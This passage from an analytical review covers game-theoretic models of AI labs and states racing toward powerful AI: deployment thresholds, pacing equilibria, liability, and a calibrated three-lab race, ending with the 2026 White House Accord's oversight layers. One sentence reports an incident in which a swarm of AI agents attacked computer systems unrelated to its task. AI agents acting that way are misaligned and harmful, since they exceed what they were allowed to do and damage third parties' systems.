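The saviour premium also assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. A state that deploys creates a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it waits, the risk is 25% multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. Deploying therefore reduces the risk only if that chance is above 80%. Below 80%, a larger D makes a state more reluctant to deploy, even if it considers itself safer than its rival.

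Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would not slow the race. It would raise estimates of D, which doesn't affect the preemption threshold, and it would speed up any state that considers itself safer. But a disaster would probably lower estimates of π too, and states have less to gain from racing for a system that is less likely to work. If both states revised π from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, even with a rival that was certain to deploy. The survival threshold would rise from 3.75 to 12 at D = 10.

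### Liability and a shared prize

A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel. Tan adds a private liability M, which the leader pays if its system proves unaligned, and the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)M)/((1 − 2S)π)

With S = 0, raising this threshold to the original survival threshold requires a liability of D. The formula in the December version of the paper sets the required liability at zero in this case, although any positive D then creates a suicide region. The revision uses a higher target, the joint break-even value, which requires a liability of M = 2D because the leader would otherwise ignore the harm to both states when it compares leading with following. At D = 10, a liability of 20 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25.

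Nobody could collect this money after an extinction, so Tan proposes that the leader deposit it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. But he still calculates the deposit as if the leader would lose it only when the system is unaligned. If the leader were certain to lose it, a smaller deposit of 2(1 − π)D would have the same effect, which is 4 instead of 20 in the example. Tan admits that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He considers liability more useful for severe disasters that people would survive, and notes that a partial deposit still delays deployment.

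The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause. The share that raises the preemption threshold to the joint break-even value is

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

This share is 40% when D is 10 and about 49% when D is 100. It is also exactly enough to eliminate the suicide region, because leading and following are then both worth zero. A smaller share still reduces the liability needed. If the follower gets 20% when D is 10, the liability needed falls from 20 to 10.

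At S = 50%, the preemption threshold becomes infinite. The follower then receives as much as the leader without paying I, so each state would rather the other deployed, even when the system is safe and valuable. Tan accepts some excessive delay as a buffer because states can't observe D or π, and they can recover more easily from a delayed benefit than from a catastrophe.

Both remedies need someone to hold the deposit or divide the prize, and no world authority exists to compel two great powers. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would match labs wishing to share data or computing power, charge them a fee for the danger that their faster progress creates, and spend the money on alignment research. By his condition, research alone closes the suicide region once π exceeds

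1 − IS/((1 − 2S)D)

With a follower's share of 20%, this means 96.7% at D = 10 and 99.7% at D = 100. Kapelko also shows that if too much of the funded research speeds up AI capabilities as well, the broker can't catch up by funding more of it.

### When states can wait until the technology is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can learn more about a technology before deploying it. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period it can wait or deploy a version of the technology, and afterwards it may advance a level. The most capable version it knows how to build is the most dangerous, while a version one level below its knowledge is safer but less likely to win. At the third level, deployment is completely safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a catastrophe.

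Consider two states that are level at the middle stage. If both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of winning and expects −e/2. Suppose that deploying the less capable version now would end the race with probability a, including a probability d of catastrophe. The state escapes the expected loss of e/2 whenever the race ends, but loses 1 if it ends in catastrophe. It therefore gains by deploying early only if

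ea > 2d

Here e is the enmity in the Armstrong model, so e is smaller when the catastrophe is worse. If a is 50% and d is 1%, the states can wait for the safe version as long as catastrophe is at least 25 times as bad as losing.

When e is somewhat higher, the laggard still holds back, and the leader either deploys the less capable version or waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the less capable version. When e is high and the laggard's technology has a good chance of working, the laggard deploys at once, at greater risk than if it had caught up first, because it has less knowledge. The leader may respond by deploying a more dangerous version to end the race before the laggard causes a catastrophe. This resembles Tan's saviour premium, but here the laggard really is more dangerous. The leader loses this motive if a catastrophe would harm only the state that caused it, although Stafford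 and colleagues find that their other main results still hold.

Tan predicts a similar last-minute gamble. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while rivals are far from deployment, but thinks a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard with little chance of winning gives up, so the danger comes from one still able to compete.

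The two papers also focus on different equilibria. When several exist, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk of catastrophe, while Tan's threshold applies to states that each expect the other to deploy. Some of the restraint that *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts therefore depends on the states coordinating on the lowest-risk equilibrium.

Making the technology safer can undo that restraint. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. The first column below gives the chance that a state causes a catastrophe when it deploys the most capable version it can build. The risk from the less capable version stays at 5%. The last column, calculated from the model's rules, gives the probability that the race ends in catastrophe.

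| Risk of most capable version | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait while one is behind; deploy the less capable version if level | 3.7% |
| 18% | Leader deploys the less capable version and laggard waits; both deploy the most capable version if level | 9.4% |
| 16% | Always deploy the most capable version | 17.1% |

Lowering the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16% raises the overall risk more than fourfold, because states start using a version they had considered too dangerous. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, since states no longer change their behaviour in response, but that risk is still about 5.3% when the most capable version is almost as safe as the less capable one.

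This reversal is less likely between bitter enemies. They may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, in which case any improvement in safety makes the race safer. For races between more moderate rivals, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on the safety of less powerful versions to give states a reason to choose those.

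## Two firms that can slow down and watch each other

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI companies need to slow the pace at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. His second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and finally to coordination with other governments.

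Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Elon Musk also supported the call (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had made a related request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

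Fudenberg and Koh use these calls to motivate *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which they finished later in September. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. The question was still practical at the end of the year. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, as Gan notes. In November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

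### Speed, safety and profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so it never falls. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, λ, which may increase with the firm's distance above the threshold.

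Until a catastrophe happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βA′)

Here α is the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and β the proportional loss from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Firms discount future payoffs at rate r and weight them by the probability that no catastrophe has happened by then.

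The examples below use α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3 per unit of time. If a unit is ten years, racing raises a firm's profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. A hazard of 0.5 is then 5% a year.

With a constant hazard, a profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r + λ − x) in total. Suppose first that two firms start level on the safety threshold, that g is 0.5, and that each must commit forever to either racing or pacing (advancing at speed g). The payoffs are as follows.

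| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, race alone | 0.556 | 0.455 | 0.370 |
| R, both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| P, both race | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.313 |
| S, pace alone | 0.303 | 0.270 | 0.238 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

If one unit of payoff is ten years of current profit, a payoff of 0.4 is four years' worth. The game changes from Deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma at a hazard of 0.5, and to a stag hunt at a hazard of 1.

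### Strategies for firms that can respond

Firms that watch each other can make threats, such as racing if the rival races. A Nash equilibrium allows threats that a firm would not want to carry out, so Fudenberg and Koh use two stricter kinds of equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each firm's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game, even points that neither firm expects to reach. A Markov perfect equilibrium also requires each firm's strategy to depend only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current safety threshold.

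Under the racing strategy, a firm always chooses speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position:

- **Behind its rival:** it races until it catches up, which adds no danger.
- **Ahead of its rival:** it chooses the most profitable moment to slow down and let the rival catch up, which may be at once, later or never.
- **Level with its rival:** it races up to the safety threshold and then advances along it at speed g. If both firms are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold reaches them. If they are far above it, they race.

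### The two cutoffs

In Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, the equilibria depend on where the hazard falls relative to two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, are the same hazards at which the game between committed firms changed.

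| Hazard at g = 0.5 | Firms that commit forever | Firms that respond at once |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Stag hunt | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, nothing a rival does can make a firm keep pacing. A firm that abandons joint pacing and races forever cannot be overtaken, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. It will therefore race whenever joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. Joint racing raises both firms' speed by 1 − g, which raises the growth rate of their profits by (1 − g)(α − β). This is worth the risk only if the hazard is smaller than the increase in the growth rate. A hazard below the lower cutoff poses no dilemma for the firms, because both prefer the race. Society may prefer pacing, since a catastrophe can destroy more than the firms' profits.

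Above the lower cutoff, both firms prefer to pace. If they had to commit, each would still race against a rival that paced, as long as the hazard was below 1. At a hazard of 0.7, racing alone has a payoff of 0.455, but a firm that starts racing gets only 0.370 when its rival can respond at once, because the rival races too.

The upper cutoff depends on whether a leader gains by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold. By pacing for a short time, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so β doesn't matter. If λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down, so always racing is no longer a best reply.

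This argument applies only when one firm is ahead. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the rival then sets the leading capability. The shared danger is the same whether the firm races or slows down, so it doesn't affect the choice, as was true against a rival who builds in the build-or-pause game. If two level firms both plan to race in all circumstances, neither can gain by changing its own plan, however high the hazard, so racing is still a Nash equilibrium above the upper cutoff. It fails the stricter test because each plan includes continuing to race when ahead, and a firm slightly ahead at the threshold would rather slow down.

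The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so rivalry alone creates the range in which both outcomes are possible. If β rose from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper one would stay at 1. Fiercer competition makes a joint race less profitable, so pacing becomes possible at lower hazards, but it gives a firm no more reason to slow down against a rival that races.

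### Starting too far above the threshold

The theorem doesn't guarantee that firms will pace from every starting point. Firms that are level with each other but already above the safety threshold face the hazard whether they race or pause, and pausing is worthwhile only if the threshold catches up soon. At a hazard of 0.7, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that firms will pause for at most 0.07 units of time, or about eight months if a unit is ten years, and will race if they would have to wait longer.

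As the hazard rises, the firms are at first willing to wait longer. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait nearly two years. The longest wait they accept peaks at about three and a half years, when the hazard is near 5, and then shortens because they are unlikely to survive a long wait, so no constant hazard would make these firms pause if safety were four years behind.

Two firms that always moved at the same speed and chose it jointly would make the same decision, so it isn't a failure to coordinate. They would do so because a catastrophe in the model means zero profit. A firm that also counted a large loss from the catastrophe itself would wait longer.

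### What a lone slowdown costs

When the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in the theorem with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value. In one of their examples, one firm is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has a capability of 0.1. Here g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

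If the leader slows to speed g, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. The leader's payoff depends on what happens then:

| Leader's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Race at once, while the rival races | 0.3448 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then both pace | 0.3699 |

Fudenberg and Koh give the first two payoffs, and the third follows from their formulas. Against a rival that always races, slowing down brings a short period of safety but loses the leader its lead, so the leader does better to race. The same slowdown raises the leader's payoff if the rival stops racing once it draws level.

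A leader that slows down could lose 1.5% or gain 7%, so it does better to slow down if it sees more than a 17% chance that its rival will too. Racing persists in this example only if each firm is fairly certain that the other will keep racing. In the build-or-pause game, by contrast, a developer sometimes had to be 90% sure that its rival would pause before pausing was the better choice. The leader risks less here because it can resume racing after seeing what its rival does.

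Firms therefore mainly need to change what they expect of one another to move from racing to pacing, and statements by their chief executives might help. But rivals that agree on how fast to develop products may break competition law. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and Constantin reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver.

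### Faster safety progress and patience

Both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − g. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one from 1 to 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, which was below both cutoffs, is now above both, so the theorem's prediction changes from racing only to pacing only. Firms that pace can now develop at 90% of full speed, so they give up little by staying safe.

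A higher hazard has the same effect. Safety work therefore favours pacing if it raises the threshold faster, but favours racing if it makes being above the threshold less dangerous. With g at 0.5, lowering the hazard from 1.2 to 0.3 moves the firms from pacing only to racing only. They faced no risk while pacing on the threshold, but racing at a hazard of 0.3 gives them a 26% chance of catastrophe in the first unit of time. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a similar reversal in their deployment model.

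Faster safety progress has less effect if the hazard starts at zero and equals κ times the distance above the threshold. For g = 0.5, both equilibria exist when κ is between about 2.9 and 7.5. As g approaches 1, this range approaches 2 to 4. Racing firms then move only slightly faster than the threshold, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less advantageous. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that even safety progress close to the maximum speed of development does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

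Firms' patience matters only if the hazard grows with distance. In that case, a race that starts at the threshold is fairly safe at first and becomes more dangerous later, and impatient firms give little weight to the later danger. In the table, only the discount rate differs from the last example.

| Discount rate r | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
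| 5 | 0.62 | Racing and pacing |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing only |

A firm that expects to run out of money soon, or whose managers expect to leave, would behave like one with a high discount rate. With a constant hazard, racing is fully dangerous from the start, so the discount rate r does not affect either cutoff.

### Strategies that depend on the past

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history of play. One is the grim trigger, also used in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. Here, it is a threat to race forever once either firm stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat is credible and sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, which gives the same lower cutoff of (1 − g)(α − β). The result also holds for other profit functions, provided a firm's own progress always adds at least a fixed proportion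 to its profit and its rival's progress never helps it. Firms must then prefer pacing at every later date too, because the agreement can't last if they will later want to leave it.

Below the lower cutoff, allowing for history rarely saves the firms from racing. Starting level on the threshold, they race in every subgame perfect equilibrium if the hazard is low and

r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

When α is 2 and β is 1, the right side is 5. The condition fails at r = 3 and λ = 0.3, so the theorem does not rule out outcomes other than racing. At r = 5 the condition holds, and racing is the only possible outcome.

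More patient firms may cooperate in a way that makes them less safe. If r + λ is below α and the hazard is between the two cutoffs, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. With r = 1.2, λ = 0.6 and, as before, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, while taking turns is worth more than 5. In the arrangement Fudenberg and Koh construct for their proof, however, the first turn lasts four units of time and carries a 91% chance of catastrophe. Both firms accept this because the model assumes that profit grows exponentially with capability, without limit, so the rare futures in which they survive are extremely profitable. The result depends heavily on that assumption.

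For less patient firms, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that applies to every subgame perfect equilibrium. They assume that r is greater than α, that g is greater than one half, and that the firms start level on the threshold. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A firm can guarantee itself the payoff from joint racing by racing forever.
2. It may be able to guarantee itself more by pausing. Its rival then leads and can choose to wait for safety. Since a catastrophe would end the rival's profits too, the rival's interest in survival also protects the firm that paused.
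3. The rival has a guarantee of its own for what comes afterwards, which makes survival more valuable to it. Repeating the argument raises both guarantees until they settle at a fixed value.
4. An equilibrium can't give either firm less than its guarantee. If a catastrophe were too likely to happen early, total profits would be too small to provide both guarantees.

The limit applies separately to each date and is informative only for early dates. Discounted profits from the distant future are small, so a late catastrophe costs the firms little and the guarantees hardly restrict it. The limit therefore rises towards 100% as the date gets later.

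### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L. A firm's progress becomes visible to its rival, earns profit and creates danger only after this lag. A firm can therefore abandon joint pacing and race unnoticed for time L, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap.

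With a constant hazard, the payoff from this secret race is a weighted average of two payoffs in the first table, racing alone and joint racing. At λ = 0.7 these are 0.455 and 0.370, while pacing is worth 0.4. The weight on racing alone is

1 − e^(−(r + λ − α + gβ)L)

With no lag the weight is zero, so the firm would get 0.370 by cheating and has no reason to do it. The average reaches 0.4 at L = 0.2, and pacing fails at any longer lag. The longest lag at which pacing works depends on the hazard, as shown below for g = 0.5.

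| Hazard λ | Longest lag | If a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing impossible | Pacing impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

In an industry where profits, discounting and danger all change ten times as quickly, the two years in the table would shrink to about ten weeks.

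Between the cutoffs, too long a lag brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher. Once the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, they can keep pacing without seeing each other at all, because racing ahead of a pacing rival is then worth less than pacing alongside it. But joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so firms that have started to race could continue.

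Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace, and by November Anthropic had begun working with them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators shorten the lag L only if rivals learn the findings. An evaluator that reported nothing to competitors until an AI model's release would leave L unchanged.

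Better information doesn't always help if firms can't restart after stopping, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and fears that the rival may be a type that never stops. If that fear is strong, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. If it is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops early. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

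### More firms, uncertain hazards and an unclear threshold

Adding firms need not undermine pacing if all of them can see and respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* finds a limit on how far firms will push the technology when they observe each other perfectly, and this result extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one has no competitor left to outrun. The cutoffs in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can also be extended to more firms. Suppose that α is 2, g is 0.5, and each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at rate 0.5. The lower cutoff is then 0.75 with two firms, 0.5 with three and 0.25 with four, because a race among more firms is less profitable for each. The upper cutoff stays at 1.

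Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If each rival has a 10% chance of racing whatever the others do, a firm with one rival faces a 10% chance of a race it can't prevent. With four rivals, the chance is 34%.

Firms in the model also agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that one firm thinks it is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.9, with g still at 0.5. The less worried firm expects at least 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The more worried firm then races too, because slowing down would cost it profit without reducing the danger. As in Polborn's model, the less cautious player determines the risk for both.

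Uncertainty about the hazard makes pacing harder even when both firms share it. If they know the hazard is 0.6, joint racing is worth 0.385 and pacing is possible. If they think it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the average hazard is still 0.6, but joint racing is worth 0.406 and pacing fails. Racing is worth more under uncertainty because payoffs are weighted by the probability of survival. Most of the value of racing comes from the case where there is no danger, and a higher hazard in the other case can't reduce the payoff after a catastrophe below zero.

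The most questionable assumption may be that the safety threshold is known. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, found that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a climate catastrophe if they know the threshold and the benefits of avoiding the catastrophe are high relative to the costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse. Laboratory experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* gave the same result, although participants still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

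These results do not carry over exactly, because countries in Barrett's setting contribute to a common effort, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other at every moment. If firms were unsure of the threshold, the expected hazard would rise gradually as they advanced instead of jumping at a known point, and firms can keep pacing when the hazard rises gradually. But they would also have to agree on what counts as pacing. A firm that believed the threshold was higher than its rival did could advance in good faith past the rival's estimate, and the rival would then start to race.

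The model also assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, g, whatever the firms do. Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger AI models from the weak ones of that time, whereas current models give them a great deal to study. If he is right, the threshold can rise quickly only once capabilities reach a certain level, and a pause before then would gain little safety. He also hopes companies would spend the extra time on alignment research. Pacing would then raise g, which would lower both cutoffs and make the slower pace easier to keep.

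## A calibrated race among three AI labs

Gan estimates how much too fast labs would go in an illustrative scenario where three of them race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the single speed best for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 5.8%.

### Capability, safety knowledge and danger

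The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI model that automates machine learning engineering, and ends with a model that outperforms human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Each lab has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It uses 5% for safety research and a fixed share of its choosing for capability research, and the rest serves customers. Halving the capability share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22, because progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for it, and because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. Better models also speed up research, so a lab at 50%, which counts as full speed, takes 15 months to get halfway and 3 months to do the rest.

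Meanwhile, the lab's stock of safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of using a model of capability F, and k is the step hazard of training a stronger one. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. At full speed, the two hazards contribute equally to the total danger, three quarters of which falls in the last three months.

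### The value of a month

A lab that slows down has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed for longer to the models it already has. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in accumulated hazard when the lab takes one month longer. At a 50% research share, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 points of hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6, so V is about 8.3% a month. If all three labs delayed by one month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

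V is smaller for slower labs, because they have less danger left to remove. If they learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is above its hurdle, the reduction in hazard that it demands in return. To find the hurdle, take a lab's payoff:

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pW)

H is the accumulated hazard from all the labs, T is the lab's arrival date, and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. The lab keeps B whether it wins or loses, and it wins the prize, W, with probability p. In the baseline, W is three times B. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

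Suppose that one of three level labs speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier:

1. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25%.
2. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth 2.5%.
3. It adds V/3 to the total hazard, because it is one of three equal sources of danger. This lowers the payoffs of all three labs, but it counts only the loss to itself.

The lab gains by speeding up as long as V/3 is below 2.75%, so its hurdle for V is about 8.3%. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points of that hurdle, the hazard the lab doesn't count contributes 0.5, and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5.

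Under a common rule, the labs speed up together, so no lab's odds improve. The gain from a month is then 0.25%, the loss is all of V, and the hurdle is 0.25%. The table also includes two intermediate cases that each remove one force.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
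| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Research continues even at a 0.06% share of a lab's computing power. After 69 months of doubling every six months, that computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the lab had in total at the start.

### Splitting the blame

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points (91%) between racing and the common rule. If the labs instead first count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards takes away only the remaining 27 points (39%). Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65%.

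The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. A lab's own reasons to hurry add up to 2.75% a month, and that figure triples because the lab counts only a third of the hazard. Much of the danger exists only when both forces are present, so that part is attributed to whichever force is removed first.

The contest matters less in a safer world. Gan repeats the exercise for a full-speed risk of 25%.

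| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk without the contest | 12% | 10% |
| Risk if labs count all the hazard they add | 33% | 8% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if it goes after the uncounted hazard | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

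In both columns, Gan adjusts the strength of the contest so that the labs race at a 50% research share. When the danger is lower, a month of delay is worth less, so a much weaker contest keeps them at that speed. The uncounted hazard still adds 0.5 points to the hurdle, so it accounts for a larger share of the gap.

### How labs respond to a greater danger

This adjustment hides how labs would react if the danger grew while the contest stayed the same. With the contest fixed at its baseline strength, Gan's results imply the following.

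| Risk at full speed | Research share the labs choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 29% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 92% | 8% | 71% |
| 98% | 3% | 70% |

These labs slow down as the danger grows, dramatically so at high levels, because V rises in proportion to the hazard while the hurdle stays at 8.3%. But the slowdown only roughly offsets the added danger, and the resulting risk stays at about 70%. In the build-or-pause game, a developer facing a rival who builds ignores the size of the loss. Here each lab responds to it, because its own speed adds to the total hazard whatever its rivals do.

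The labs' choices also depend on how bad they think the catastrophe would be. The payoff above is survival-weighted, so it counts only the loss of the business and the prize. Apart from discounting, a lab that also cared about the catastrophe's other harms would behave as if B were larger. If B were three times as large and the prize unchanged, the labs would cut their research share to 8.4%, and the risk would fall to 49%.

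### More labs, or one careful lab

Adding labs raises the hurdle, because each lab takes into account a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs race at an 11% research share with a 53% risk, while four race at the maximum of 95% with an 81% risk. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every extra lab brings its own full hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then declines, but the total risk rises with each lab up to five, the largest number Gan tests. In his model, each lab keeps its own computing power as others join, whereas the labs in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool.

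One lab acting alone reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs make the same cut.

Rivals respond even less to a small slowdown by one lab, and in the baseline they don't respond at all. They would slow down a little too if the prize were larger, and speed up if it were smaller. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If such a limit delayed one of the three labs by two weeks, the risk would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, and that lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from 33.3% to 32.6%.

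A voluntary agreement on the common rule would not last in this model, because once all three labs are at 0.06%, a lab that saves a month gains 2.75% and adds less than 0.1% to the hazard it faces. Enforcement therefore depends on knowing how each lab uses its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit on research inputs needs such checks, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the limit.

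### Publishing every finding

Labs would also slow to the common rule's pace, without anyone setting a speed, if each immediately published all its capability findings. They would then share a single frontier, so a lab that did more research would speed up its rivals' arrival as much as its own and could not improve its odds of winning the prize. Its research would also raise the hazard in the same proportion as it hastened its own arrival, so the lab would weigh the two as a common rule does. Publication thus removes both the contest and the uncounted hazard, while removing the contest alone would leave the labs at 0.33%.

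Gan presents this as an ideal case. Any delay before publication gives the lab that made the discovery a head start, private research makes the labs compete again, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the same incentive more narrowly. They would require labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research whose results they must publish. A lab that used this share to improve its models would be using its own computing power to produce results its competitors could also use. But labs might keep their best algorithms out of such work to avoid leaking them, making the safety research less useful. Lifland and colleagues would rather see all AI research published under an international agreement than by the United States alone.

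### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because it lets each lab choose its own research share and so leaves the hurdle at 8.3%.

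The terms support his reading. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

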